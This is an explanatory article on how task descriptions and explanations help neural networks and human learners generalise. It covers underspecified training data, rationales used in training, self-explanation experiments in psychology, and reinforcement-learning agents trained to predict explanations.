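# Language as Task Description and as Explanation: How Words Help Neural Networks Generalise

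## Telling a learner its task, and having it explain

People and neural networks can learn a task from examples, from words about it, or from both. Someone can tell the learner what to do before it starts, and can explain why a particular answer is right or wrong once it has been given. The learner can also give that explanation.

A *task description* specifies what to do; phrased as a command, it is an *instruction*. A *demonstration* is a worked example, usually an input paired with its correct output. An *explanation* links a particular case or choice to the general structure that makes it right or wrong. Researchers who study language models, the networks that learn to predict text, call an explanation of one answer a *rationale*. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) gives both a task description and an explanation for the question of how many hours it takes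 to travel from Addis Ababa to Dessie. The task description, which applies to every question of this kind, specifies that travel times should be by car. The explanation, which applies only to this question, is that the cities are 400 km apart by road and a car might average 50 km/h, so the trip would take about eight hours.

Not every true statement is an explanation. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an oven. Saying that turning on the oven heats it up for baking is an explanation, because it connects an action to a goal. It may also be true that the oven is silver, but that explains nothing unless the colour matters to the task.

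### What examples leave open

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. To train one, engineers feed it an input, compare its output with the correct one, and compute a *loss*, a number that grows with the error. They then shift every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat this over thousands or millions of examples. *Fine-tuning* continues this process on a network that has already been trained. Nobody states the rule behind the examples. Training moves the weights towards a setting that produces the correct outputs, and there are usually many such settings.

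In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) considers fitting a polynomial of very high order to a few points on a straight line. Many such polynomials pass through every point, and most of them swing wildly in between. Adding a penalty that grows steeply with the order of each term selects the straight line, because it fits the data with the smallest penalty. Wilson argues that neural networks have a similar soft bias toward simple solutions, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) reports that the existing explanations for why networks generalise all rely on some such bias.

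Learning a simple rule helps only if it is the rule the teacher meant. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers (the network design behind today's language models) to label strings of brackets as valid or not. Every valid string in the training data had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and nested them properly, while every invalid string failed on both counts. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. They were then tested on strings like "))((", which have equal numbers of each bracket but are not properly nested. One group of networks accepted nearly all of these strings, another rejected most, and a small third group labelled them by the first bracket alone. A network's depth and its random starting weights both influenced which rule it followed.

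Equal counts and proper nesting are *confounded features* here because they always occur together in training, so the data cannot show which one matters. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same problem in working systems for images, medical scans, text and patient records. Networks that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, performed equally well on ordinary tests but differently on harder ones.

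"It generalises" can mean several things. The weakest claim is that a learner handles new inputs from the same source as its training examples. A random split into training and test data can measure only this. A stronger claim is *out-of-distribution generalisation*, which means good performance on cases that differ systematically from the training cases, like the disordered brackets. A still stronger claim, of a different kind, is that the learner can apply what it learned to a new task. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) reviewed 449 papers on generalisation in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*. They warn that with large language models it is often hard to tell whether a task is new, since outsiders rarely know what was in the training data.

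Language models can also learn a task from the *prompt*, the text they receive before they answer, without changing their weights. This is called *in-context learning*. If the prompt contains only the question or a task description, with no demonstrations, the model works *zero-shot*, though its training data may well have included examples of the task.

### Eight rules, three cards

Suppose a learner must sort cards into a left and a right pile. Each card shows four of eight pictures: star, moon, sun, tree, fish, bird, key and bell. Cards that show one particular picture go left, and the rest go right. The learner knows this but not which picture it is, so there are eight possible rules. The teacher has the moon in mind.

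| Card | Correct pile | Rules still possible |
|---|---|---|
| star, moon, sun, tree | left | star, moon, sun, tree |
| star, moon, fish, bird | left | star, moon |
| star, sun, fish, key | right | moon |

Each labelled card rules out half of the remaining rules, so the learner needs three cards to identify a rule that could be given in one sentence, such as "moon cards go left". With 1,024 possible rules, it would need ten cards, but one sentence would still be enough.

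That is the best case for the cards, since the teacher picked each one to split the field evenly. If a coin toss decides whether each picture appears on a card, any given wrong rule has an even chance of surviving that card. Three such cards then isolate the right rule only about 39% of the time, and six about 90%. And if the moon and the star always appear together, no number of cards will separate them. The sentence still does. (How many demonstrations a description is worth to a real language model is something researchers have since measured.)

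The sentence can also be vague, wrong, or made of words the learner cannot connect to what it sees. "Things in the night sky go left" is vague because it could mean the star or the moon, so it tells the learner as much as two cards would, instead of three. If the learner is wrongly told "star" and is certain of it, it rules out the true rule and will get the third card wrong however many times it comes up. Only a learner that keeps some doubt can recover. A network that has only processed images learns nothing from the word "moon" until its training connects the word to pixels.

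Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment like this in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*. People and language models had to label sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon" with X or Y. The label could depend on the animal or on the outdoor location, and two labelled examples fit both rules. When the instruction didn't name the relevant category, people and many of the models scored about 50%, no better than guessing. When it did, people were perfect on all but one of six tasks, and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 came close. The older davinci model, which was about as large but had not been trained on human feedback, did poorly. So a model needed training to be able to use the instruction.

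More examples also settled the question, but text-davinci-002 then clearly beat the human participants, who had done best with the sentence describing the task. Even so, over a run of up to twenty labelled sentences, the model stayed well short of an ideal reasoner. The models date from 2022, so their scores are little evidence of what current ones can do, but the change in ranking is still informative.

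Oddly, when the hidden rule was whether the sentence contained a negation, people scored 100% even without being told the rule. They presumably already had a preference, much as the bracket networks did, and this time it matched the rule.

### Input, target or prior

An explanation tied to one answer can enter training in three ways, which Hase and Bansal (2022) set out in a shorter version of their paper. They treat training as a search for the weights θ that are most probable given the inputs X and the labels Y:

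p(θ | X, Y) ∝ p(Y | X, θ) · p(θ)

The first factor on the right measures how well a setting of the weights predicts the labels. The second, the *prior*, measures how plausible that setting was before any labels were seen. In the card game, θ is the rule, each of the eight rules starts with a prior of one eighth, and every labelled card multiplies a rule's score by one or zero. An explanation can go into X, Y, or p(θ).

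**As an input**, an explanation is text the learner reads alongside the case. The learner still needs explanations after training, when it is given new cards. If a person has to write one for each card, and writes "has a moon, so left", that person has already sorted the card. Hase and Bansal call this leaking the label. Common ways to avoid it are to retrieve explanations of similar past cases or to put a few explained demonstrations in the prompt.

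**As a target**, the explanation is something the learner has to produce (*explanation as output*). The network must name the pile and also write "because it has a moon". In a deck where moon and star always go together, a network that tracks only the star can get every pile right, but it has no basis for writing "moon" when the explanation depends on telling the two pictures apart. The same weights do both jobs, so the hope is that learning to write the explanation will change how the network sorts, but this is not guaranteed. By 2022 several groups had trained networks to write coherent explanations of text-classification answers, and Hase and Bansal found no gain in accuracy in any of that work.

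**As a prior**, the explanation changes which settings of the weights count as plausible before the learner sees any data. With eight rules this is easy, because "moon" moves all the probability onto one of them. With millions of weights, it requires what Hase and Bansal call an interpretation, a procedure that turns words into a constraint on the network. The procedure can penalise the network for relying on the wrong part of the input, use a second network that reads text and outputs weights, or generate labelled data from the words.

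Task descriptions can also take that last route. In *Compile by Training* (2026), a user writes a specification, for instance to extract paper identifiers from links to PDFs and ignore links to abstracts. Large teacher models turn the specification into input–output pairs, which are used to train a small set of add-on weights, so the network learns from examples even though the user supplies none.

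The borders between the roles are soft. Take a straight-line relation between x₁ and y whose slope depends on a switch x₂:

y = β₁₁x₁ + β₁₂x₁x₂

We can describe x₂ as an ordinary input or as selecting which function applies, with slope β₁₁ when x₂ is off and β₁₁ + β₁₂ when it is on. In the second description, x₂ is a *task representation*, which in a trained network means the internal state that determines which task the network performs.

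Hase and Bansal devised an artificial task in which the label depends on whether one integer outnumbers another in a sequence, and the explanation specifies which integers to count. With 5,000 training sequences, a model that looked up past explanations passed 98% accuracy, about 37 points above a model without them. Ten times the data brought the model without explanations only to 87%. This large effect came from a task designed so that the explanation supplies exactly the missing information. In the 2021 version of the paper, they also tried three existing datasets with explanations for individual answers and found no improvement. A language model may already have the information in such explanations, or be able to infer it from the labels.

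### Before the answer, or only in training

In *chain of thought*, a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can perform one after another before it produces the next word. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), writing T intermediate tokens (words or pieces of words) raises that limit to T steps, because each token is fed back in and later computation can build on it. Networks can also gain sequential steps without writing words, by running their own layers repeatedly, as *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses. So if a model answers better after explaining, the improvement may come from the content of the explanation or from the extra computation.

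An explanation that serves only as a training target cannot help in that way, because nobody asks for it at test time. The usual device is an *auxiliary loss*, an extra training objective that shapes what the network represents. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023) writes it as

L = L(label) + λ · L(rationale)

where λ sets how much the rationale counts. A prefix on the input tells the network whether to produce the label or the rationale, and in use it produces only labels.

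*Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2024) compared the two arrangements by fine-tuning small models on a larger model's rationales, placed either before or after the answer. A model trained to give the rationale second can stop generating once it has answered. On a set of commonsense questions, GPT-2, a small early language model, scored 63.1% when trained on labels alone, 67.2% with rationales before the answer and 70.9% with rationales after it. When the words of each rationale were shuffled, accuracy fell to 34.6% with the rationale first but was still 69.6% with the rationale second. The gain from rationales placed after the answer therefore did not depend on a coherent argument. A few key words linking the question to the answer, which are an explanation only in a weak sense, worked just as well.

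The gain is not reliable either. Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, ran similar comparisons on Chinese reading and classification tasks. Their smallest model averaged 73.4 when trained on labels alone and 68.1 when a rationale followed each label. They attribute the drop to every token counting equally towards the loss, which lets a long rationale outweigh a one-word label. Averaging the label and rationale losses separately before adding them raised the score to 77.0.

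### Does language help, and can it replace examples?

A simpler question is whether a learner does better with the words than without them on new inputs, new tasks or shifted conditions. A fair comparison must rule out the effects of extra computation, leaked labels and a few well-placed key words, since any of these can be mistaken for understanding. It should also account for annotators' time. *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022) cites a study in which marking the relevant passages took annotators twice as long as labelling alone, so it may be fairer to compare one explained example with two that are only labelled.

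Whether language can replace examples is harder to settle. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) note that a description alone sometimes works nearly as well as a few demonstrations in the prompt, and that the two together often work better still. They also argue for testing how flexibly a learner can apply what it has learned, not only whether it gets the next case right. In the card game, a learner who worked through the three cards has seen two moons and has some idea how this deck draws them, while a learner who got only the sentence has seen none. If the next deck has thin crescents, or the teacher swaps the piles, it is not obvious which learner will cope better.

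## People who explain while they learn

Students who explain new material to themselves as they study tend to learn more than students who don't. Psychologists call this the *self-explanation effect*. It is the human version of explanation as output, except that a network is usually given the correct explanation to imitate, while these students have to come up with their own, often with nobody checking it.

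The early evidence was only correlational. Starting with Chi and colleagues in 1989, researchers found that students who explained more also learned more. But a student who has understood a page has more to say about it. Explaining could therefore be a result of learning instead of its cause, as Bisra (2020) points out in *Inducing self-explanation*.

Experiments prompt some learners to explain and give others a different task. In 1994 Chi and colleagues had eighth-graders read a text about blood circulation. One group explained each line after reading it, and the other read each line twice. The explainers learned more, but they also spent nearly twice as long on the text, about an extra hour. Their gain might have come from the extra time, from closer attention, or from simply putting thoughts into words.

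### A rule about robots' feet

Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, designed three experiments to separate these possibilities. Participants studied eight alien robots, four "glorps" and four "drents". Colour was unrelated to category. Three of the four glorps had square bodies and three of the four drents had round ones, so body shape predicted the category correctly for 75% of the robots. All the glorps had pointy feet and all the drents had flat feet, so the feet predicted it for all eight, but this pattern was harder to see because every robot's feet were a different shape.

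The examples in this study showed which rule was right, whereas the training data for the bracket networks in the previous section could not. Everyone could see one round glorp and one square drent, which were enough to prove that body shape did not always distinguish glorps from drents.

In each experiment, one group explained why particular robots might be glorps or drents, and a comparison group did something else. All participants then sorted new robots and said what they thought the difference was between glorps and drents.

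| What the comparison group did | Explainers who gave the foot rule | Others who gave the foot rule |
|---|---|---|
| Described each robot | 26 of 75 | 6 of 75 |
| Thought aloud about two robots that fitted the body rule | 22 of 60 | 8 of 60 |
| Thought aloud about the two exceptions to the body rule | 26 of 60 | 8 of 60 |
| Studied freely | 17 of 60 | 8 of 60 |

The describers spent the same 50 seconds on each robot as the explainers, looked at it closely and typed what they saw, so time, attention and the use of language cannot account for the explainers' lead. Describers mentioned the feet more often than explainers did, but they tended to write "triangle" where an explainer might write "pointy".

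Describing might still have held people back by keeping their attention on details. Thinking aloud is less restrictive, since people can say whatever crosses their minds. In the think-aloud experiment, the researchers also told everyone beforehand that they would have to sort robots later, so everyone had a reason to look for a rule, not just the explainers. Free study removes the remaining worry that the comparison task itself interfered with people's learning, because those participants only had to look at all eight robots for two minutes and prepare for the test.

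To check that people had learned "pointy" and "flat" rather than memorised eight shapes, the experimenters also showed robots with new feet. The foot rule put these robots in one category, while body shape and overall resemblance to the old robots put them in the other. In the thinking-aloud experiment, 51 of the 120 explainers sorted at least seven of the eight by their feet, against 21 of the 120 others. Explainers were also more accurate on new feet than describers. In the free-study experiment, explainers did better on the sorting tests as a whole.

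The effect is large, but even among the explainers most people missed the rule. The prompt is also a blunt tool, because people explain without being asked. In the free-study group, 23 of 60 said afterwards that they had been trying to explain the categories. Across both groups in that experiment, 19 of the 52 people who reported explaining found the foot rule, against 6 of the other 68. (This is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, since someone who has found a rule may be readier to say that they were looking for one.)

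In a memory test, describers were better than explainers at telling the robots they had studied from similar new ones, at least for the six robots that fitted the body rule. The difference was clearest among people who reported neither rule, so it probably didn't arise because explainers had found the foot rule and stopped paying attention to the rest. Explainers remembered about as well as people who thought aloud or studied freely, so it is more likely that describing helps memory than that explaining harms it.

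### Which rule comes to mind

Williams and Lombrozo base their account on a view from philosophy that explaining something means showing that it is an instance of a general pattern. We can explain Bob's cold by saying that he caught a germ from someone, because germs that pass between people generally make them ill. A pattern that covers more cases makes a better explanation. "It has a square body" explains three glorps but not the round one, so a person who wants to explain all of them has a reason to keep looking for a broader pattern.

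Two details of the describing experiment fit this account. First, the prompt affected which rule participants found, but explainers were no more likely than describers to find one. By their own reports, 40 of the 75 explainers used either the foot rule or the body rule, compared with 46 of the 75 describers. Second, explainers also used more general words for colours, such as "warm", although colour was no help. They seem to have been trying out broader descriptions of whatever they saw.

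A sceptic could reply that "explain why this is a glorp" simply hints that glorps have a defining feature. The free-study experiment is evidence against the simplest version of this objection. Explainers estimated a 38% chance, on average, that a single feature separated all the robots, and the others estimated 42%. A subtler version is harder to rule out, but Williams and Lombrozo doubt that it competes with their account, because they would roughly expect a request for an explanation to make people look for a defining feature.

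In the thinking-aloud experiment, about two thirds of the people who thought aloud and whose answers the researchers recorded knew that some robots broke the body rule, but few of them found a better rule. Explaining these exceptions may have helped more than explaining ordinary robots, but only some measures showed a reliable difference.

Explaining may help people think of the right rule, or it may help them recognise it once they have thought of it. The card game in the previous section could not distinguish between these possibilities, because the learner started with all eight possible rules and only had to eliminate some. Participants in the robot study had no such list, so they had to think of "pointy" before they could check it.

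Brockbank and Walker (2022), in *Explanation impacts hypothesis generation, but not evaluation, during learning*, tested hypothesis generation and evaluation separately. Their participants saw eight fishing lures, each made of two stacked shapes, and learned which ones had caught a fish. The successful lures all had a pointy shape at the bottom. After each lure, half of the 86 participants explained the result and half described the lure. When asked for the best rule, 51% of the explainers gave a correct one, compared with 19% of the describers. Explainers mentioned fewer features, about one per lure compared with nearly four for describers. But they were much more likely to use a general term or to suggest how the lure worked, such as that a rounded piece gave the fish nothing to latch onto.

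Then the researchers showed everyone a list of candidate rules, with the evidence still on the screen, and asked how good each one was. Both groups rated the pointy rule near the top of the scale. Explainers rated it slightly higher according to one statistical test, but there was no difference according to another, so Brockbank and Walker ran a second experiment with 164 people and a 100-point scale. Explainers gave the correct rule 81 points on average and describers gave it 85, which was not a reliable difference. The describers had no trouble recognising the rule when they saw it, but most of them hadn't thought of it themselves.

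This may not hold when checking a rule is hard. Brockbank and Walker cite an earlier study of statistics problems, where explaining helped even people who already had the correct procedure. Checking was easy in their own task because all the evidence was in view.

If explaining mainly helps people think of a rule, it should help less once they have been told the rule. Work with children partly supports this, depending on what they are told. In *Promoting Transfer*, Rittle-Johnson (2006) gave 85 children aged 8 to 11 problems like 5 + 3 + 7 = 5 + __. Many children of this age read the equals sign as "get the total" and write 15 or 20. The experimenter taught some of the 85 a correct procedure and left the others to invent one. Children who then had to explain why answers were right or wrong did better on unfamiliar problems, both immediately and two weeks later, whether or not they had been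 taught the procedure.

However, Rittle-Johnson, Loehr and Durkin (2017), in *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, describe two later experiments in which prompts to explain added nothing once the children had been taught what the equals sign means. A child taught only a procedure still has to work out why it works, but teaching the concept behind it had apparently already supplied what explaining would have helped the children find.

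### How large the gain is

A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many experiments. In 2018 Bisra and four colleagues published one on prompts to self-explain, with 69 comparisons and 5,917 learners. The average effect was *g* = 0.55, where

g ≈ (average score of explainers − average score of the others) / standard deviation

and the standard deviation measures how widely scores vary within a group. On a test where that is 10 points, explainers would score 5.5 points higher. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average explainer does better than about 71% of the comparison group. Pick one learner from each group at random, and the explainer will have the higher score about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Bisra compares the figure with published averages of 0.55 for peer tutoring and 0.50 for mastery learning, in which students must master each unit before moving on.

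Results varied a good deal around that average. About 65% of the variance could not be explained by chance differences between samples, so the kind of study matters.

The size of the effect depended on what the comparison group did. It averaged 0.67 when learners in that group got no extra explanation or activity, 0.35 when they read an explanation written for them, and 0.30 when they used some other study technique. So a fair part of the overall effect comes from comparing explainers with people who were doing less. The 0.35 comes from only six studies, but it still suggests that producing an explanation helps people learn more than reading one does. In mathematics, however, the few direct comparisons that Rittle-Johnson and colleagues discuss found that students learned about as much from explanations they were given as from ones they produced.

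The effect also varied with the kind of explanation. Prompts to define or elaborate a concept had an average effect of 0.87 over 13 studies. Prompts for learners to explain their own planning or performance averaged 0.19 over three studies, which could not be distinguished from zero. The most puzzling difference was between regions. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) lists an average effect of 1.91 for six East Asian studies and 0.53 for 42 North American ones.

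Bisra had expected explaining to help more on transfer tests, where learners apply what they know to something new, than on recall tests. The average effects were nearly the same, 0.53 and 0.50. This is some evidence against the idea that explaining especially helps generalisation, although only six of the studies tested recall alone.

The meta-analysis can't reliably show how much of the gain is due to extra time, because 47 of the 69 comparisons lacked information about how long each group took. The effect was 0.72 in the 16 studies where explainers measurably took longer and 0.41 in the five where both groups took equally long, but this difference could be due to chance.

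Rittle-Johnson and colleagues also carried out a meta-analysis, of 26 published experiments on mathematics alone, and they separated tests on the same day from later ones. Their effect sizes are on the same scale as *g*:

| What the test measured | Same day | One week to one month later |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a procedure | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Understanding concepts | 0.33 | −0.05 |
| Adapting a procedure to new kinds of problem | 0.46 | 0.32 |

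Only transfer, in the last row, shows a reliable gain after a delay, and that estimate comes from six experiments, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.63. Transfer shows a larger gain than the other two outcomes here, unlike in the broader meta-analysis. There is no good evidence that the benefit for those two outcomes lasts even a few weeks.

The evidence from classrooms is even more limited. Only seven of the experiments took place there, four with computer tutoring systems and three in college courses. Of the three college experiments, only the one that first trained students in how to explain found a benefit. Across all the experiments, gains in conceptual understanding were also larger when students were trained to explain or given a partly written explanation to complete. Without this help, students often just repeat the steps they took.

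Prompts can also draw attention away from what they don't ask about. In some of these experiments, questions about concepts improved students' understanding but made them worse at the calculations. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* reports that worked examples helped less in studies that added prompts to self-explain. For a teacher, 0.55 is therefore probably too optimistic a forecast. It averages many short studies, most of which gave the comparison group nothing extra to do.

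### When the pattern has exceptions

The robots had a perfect rule, and explaining helped people find it. If explaining makes people look for broad patterns, it should do harm when the broadest pattern available is wrong. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) tested this prediction in *The Hazards of Explanation*.

In their first experiment, 240 people learned to sort ten vehicles into two categories, Dax and Kez. Each description included a colour that no other vehicle had and a feature that suggested a climate. A Dax might drive on glaciers or have heavy insulation, and a Kez might drive in jungles. The other features were irrelevant. Participants guessed a vehicle's category, saw the right answer, and then spent seven seconds either explaining it or thinking aloud. They repeated the ten vehicles until they got all of them right or had done 15 rounds.

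For half of the participants, the climate pattern always held. For the other half, the experimenters swapped the climate features of two vehicles in each round, so that the pattern held for only eight of the ten. The colours still worked perfectly, but people had to memorise ten separate facts to use them.

With the unreliable pattern, 52% of the explainers never completed a perfect round, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. With the reliable pattern, explainers were slightly faster, but the difference could have been due to chance. Afterwards, explainers in both conditions knew the climate features better and the colours worse than those who thought aloud. When a test item combined a Dax colour with a Kez climate, explainers were more likely than the others to classify it by the climate.

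In the second experiment, which used people instead of vehicles, 164 participants learned whether each of ten individuals donated to charity rarely or often. In one condition, age and personality each predicted the answer perfectly, and in the other, each did so with two exceptions. Names and photographs always identified the person. Both groups had the same amount of study time. This time the comparison group expected to give explanations later, so both groups had reason to think the behaviour could be explained.

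Explaining made no difference to the number of errors when the patterns were reliable, but when the patterns had exceptions, explainers made about half a standard deviation more errors. The gap was clearest on the individuals who broke the patterns. It appeared by the second of five rounds and remained in the fifth, after participants had seen the correct answer for each of these people four times.

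These results fit Williams and Lombrozo's account much better than the idea that explaining simply makes people try harder or pay more attention. If that were all it did, explaining should have helped people with names and colours too. But neither experiment showed a reliable gain in speed or accuracy even when the pattern was perfect, possibly because the pattern, unlike the foot rule, was easy enough to find without prompting.

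In both sets of experiments, exceptions gave explainers a reason to look for a better rule, but only the first set had one to find. Explainers who saw a round glorp could replace the body rule with a better one, while those who saw a Dax built for the jungle had only a list of colours to learn. Someone who has just met an exception can't tell which of these situations they are in, and Williams and colleagues leave it to future work to say when explaining an exception leads to a better rule. They also note that ignoring exceptions is sometimes right. If two of the ten labels had been mistakes, the people who stuck to the climate pattern would have been better prepared for the next vehicle than those who had memorised all ten.

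## Agents trained to predict explanations of their choices

The people who sorted robots and fishing lures had to think up their own explanations. In *Tell me why!*, the source of the oven example, Lampinen and colleagues gave neural networks an easier task. Each time a network made a choice, a program wrote the correct explanation, and the network learned to predict it. The researchers tested whether this would also improve the network's choices.

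The networks learned by *reinforcement learning*. Such a network, called an *agent*, tries actions in a simulated world and sometimes earns a numerical *reward*. Training makes the actions that led to a reward more likely. Nobody shows the agent the correct action, and a reward of zero doesn't reveal what was wrong with its choice.

### Why three objects are not enough

In an *odd-one-out* task, the agent has to pick the one object out of four that is unique in some respect. In the following set, based on an illustration in *Tell me why!*, the answer is object 2 because it is the only green one.

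| Object | Colour | Shape | Texture | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | purple | pentagon | striped | large |
| 2 | green | pentagon | striped | small |
| 3 | purple | triangle | solid | small |
| 4 | purple | triangle | solid | large |

Suppose the agent has seen only the first three objects. Object 1 is the only large one, object 2 is the only green one, and object 3 is the only triangle and the only solid one, so any of them could be the answer. Knowing that the irrelevant features always come in pairs doesn't help, because the fourth object could match any three of these four features and leave the remaining one unique. The agent can rule out every feature except colour only when it sees that object 4 is a large, solid, purple triangle.

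The relevant feature changes from one *episode*, or round of the task, to the next, so the agent can't just learn to look for odd colours. Lampinen and colleagues built two versions. In the 2D version, the agent moves around a room nine squares by nine and chooses an object by walking onto it. The objects differ in colour, shape, texture and position (in a corner, for example). In the 3D version, size replaces shape, and the agent looks around a room from a first-person view and grabs the object it chooses. It often can't see all four objects at once, so it has to compare what it sees with what it remembers. In both versions, the agent gets a reward of 1 for a correct choice and nothing for a wrong one.

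### One memory, several outputs

The agent's *visual encoder* turns each image into a list of numbers. Its *memory*, a transformer, combines these numbers with earlier images and the latest reward. The memory's output, h, summarises the episode so far. Several small networks, called *heads*, take h as input. The policy head selects the next action, a value head estimates how much reward is still to come, and the explanation head generates a sentence, one word at a time.

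The training objective adds the explanation as an auxiliary loss:

L = L(RL) + λ · L(explanation)

L(explanation) = − Σⱼ log p(wⱼ | h, w₁, …, wⱼ₋₁)

L(RL) is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, and wⱼ is the j-th word of the correct explanation. The second formula is the *cross-entropy* of the words. If the head gives the correct word "green" a probability of 0.1, that word adds 2.3 to the loss, and at a probability of 0.9 it adds 0.1. Lampinen and colleagues set λ to 0.033 for most tasks and 0.2 for the hardest, so that the two losses were similar in size early in training.

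Because the policy head doesn't receive the explanation as input, predicting explanations can improve the agent's choices only by changing the encoder and the memory, which both heads depend on. The explanation head can't reliably produce "green" unless h encodes which object has a unique colour, so training pushes h to encode this information, which the policy head can then use too.

The program wrote two kinds of sentence. *Property explanations* came before the choice, whenever the agent was next to an object or facing it up close, and took the form "This is a red horizontal-striped triangle in-the-corner". *Reward explanations* came after the choice. In a talk about the work, Lampinen and colleagues gave the examples "Correct, it is uniquely large" and "Incorrect, other objects are large, purple, striped, or pentagons". The second would be the right sentence for object 1 above.

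Only the reward explanations clearly link a choice to the structure of the task. The property explanations are descriptions, though Lampinen and colleagues count them as explanations because they mention only features that can matter. The reward explanations differ in how much the agent must know to produce them. A wrongly chosen object shares each of its features with some other object, so the "incorrect" sentence lists them all, and the agent can write it after looking at that object alone. To finish "Correct, it is uniquely…", the agent has to know how the object differs from the other three.

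### Hard features and easy ones

The agents did much better when they learned to predict explanations. The table gives their average accuracy at the end of training, including two results from the magic wand experiment described later in this section.

| Task | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, 2D | 91.3% | 61.9% |
| Odd one out, 3D | 92.7% | 29.5% |
| Magic wand, easy levels | 96.9% | 24.0% |
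| Magic wand, hard levels | 90.5% | 24.6% |

Guessing among four objects would give about 25%, so the 3D agents trained without explanations had learned almost nothing. The 2D agents trained without explanations scored 62% because they had learned part of the task. They solved it when the odd object was in an unusual position, and sometimes when it had an unusual colour, but they hardly learned shape or texture. Agents trained with explanations learned all four features. Those trained without them resembled the people in the robot study who settled for body shape, although those people's rule worked for most of the robots.

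Further runs suggest that the easy features, position and colour, were part of the reason agents without explanations failed to learn about shape and texture. When only position and colour could matter, these agents learned as fast as those with explanations. When only shape and texture could matter, they made some progress, which they hadn't done when the easy features could matter too. An agent that already earns a reward in some episodes by checking positions may have little pressure to learn a more general strategy. Explanations still sped up learning of shape and texture, but Lampinen and colleagues ran only two agents per condition here.

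### Explanations that settle an ambiguous task

In the next experiment, the training data didn't show which feature mattered. The correct object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn every reward by using any one of the three. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, while the fourth had no unique feature.

The rewards in training were equally compatible with three rules, which were to choose the object with the odd colour, the odd shape or the odd texture. In the test, agents trained without explanations chose the odd colour 55% of the time, the odd shape 24% and the odd texture 15%. Other agents had the same tasks and rewards, but their explanations mentioned only one feature. Agents with colour explanations chose the odd colour 95.5% of the time, those with shape explanations chose the odd shape 87.5%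 of the time, and those with texture explanations chose the odd texture 86.2% of the time. So explanations can determine how an agent generalises when the rewards don't favour any one rule.

This is like the card game in which the moon and the star always appear together, except that here only the *uniqueness* of the three features was confounded, not the features themselves. Triangles came in many colours, so the agent could learn that "triangle" referred to a shape. If every triangle had been red and every red object a triangle, the agent could have predicted the word "triangle" from the colour, and the explanations might not have helped.

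The result also has more than one interpretation. The agents may have learned that shape was the reason for the reward. Or practice at naming shapes may have made shape the easiest feature to read from h, so the policy head relied on it, as it relied on colour without explanations. Lampinen and colleagues describe the effect as drawing the agent's attention to a feature, which fits either interpretation.

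The effect also appears without reinforcement learning. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues repeated the experiment with agents that learned by copying the recorded actions of an expert program. These agents also followed whichever feature their explanations had mentioned, although the expert's actions were the same in every case.

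### Learning to experiment

In the third experiment, the agent had to find out for itself which feature determined the reward. Each episode consisted of four trials, and the relevant feature (colour, shape or texture) was the same in all of them. In the first three trials, no object was unique to begin with, but the agent had a "magic wand" that could change one feature of one object. In the fourth, the wand didn't work, and three of the objects were each unique in a different feature. The reward for a correct choice was 1 in each of the first three trials and 10 in the last, so the agent had an incentive to use the early trials to gather information.

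On the easy levels, all four objects started out the same in colour, shape and texture. The agent could turn one of them blue and pick it up. If it earned a reward, colour was the relevant feature, and if not, it could try shape next. On the hard levels, each colour, shape and texture was shared by two objects. If two objects were red and two were blue, turning a red one blue left three blue objects and one red one, so the agent had to pick up the remaining red object instead of the one it had changed.

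As the table above shows, agents without explanations did no better than guessing on either level, while agents with explanations succeeded at least 90% of the time. (Levels of intermediate difficulty also helped them progress from the easy ones to the hard ones.)

The explanations in this experiment named the hidden feature, as in "incorrect, the dimension is shape, and other objects are squares". The agents couldn't read the explanations, which would have revealed the answer, and only had to predict them. To predict them reliably, the agents had to keep track of what they had tried and whether it had worked, which they also needed to do for the final choice.

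Still, this is a strong form of help, because the explanation loss corrects the agent's guess about the hidden feature on every trial, whereas the reward only reflects whether its choice happened to work. Lampinen and colleagues mention earlier studies in which agents learned better when they had to predict hidden facts about their task, without any sentences. The wand experiment therefore shows that predicting the right facts helps, but not that the facts must be in words.

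In the basic 2D task, either kind of explanation was enough on its own, though agents learned faster with both. In 3D, property explanations helped more, perhaps because naming an object's features made them easier to remember once the object was out of sight. On the hard wand levels, agents learned nothing from property explanations alone and needed both kinds to master the task. These comparisons include only two runs for each kind of explanation on its own.

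### What the controls rule out

Agents that received the explanations as input but did not have to predict them did no better than agents with no explanations, so access to the information was not enough to improve performance. Agents that both received and predicted the explanations did worse than agents that only predicted them, presumably because they could copy each sentence from input to output without working anything out.

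This comparison is the paper's main evidence that producing explanations works better than receiving them, but it puts reading at a disadvantage. The agent receives a reward explanation after the only choice in an episode, too late to influence that choice, and a property explanation only repeats what the agent can already see. Reading explanations helped a great deal in Hase and Bansal's artificial task, where the explanations supplied information that was otherwise missing. Lampinen and colleagues also didn't try giving the agent each sentence just after the agent had predicted it, which would be closer to how a language model reads its own words.

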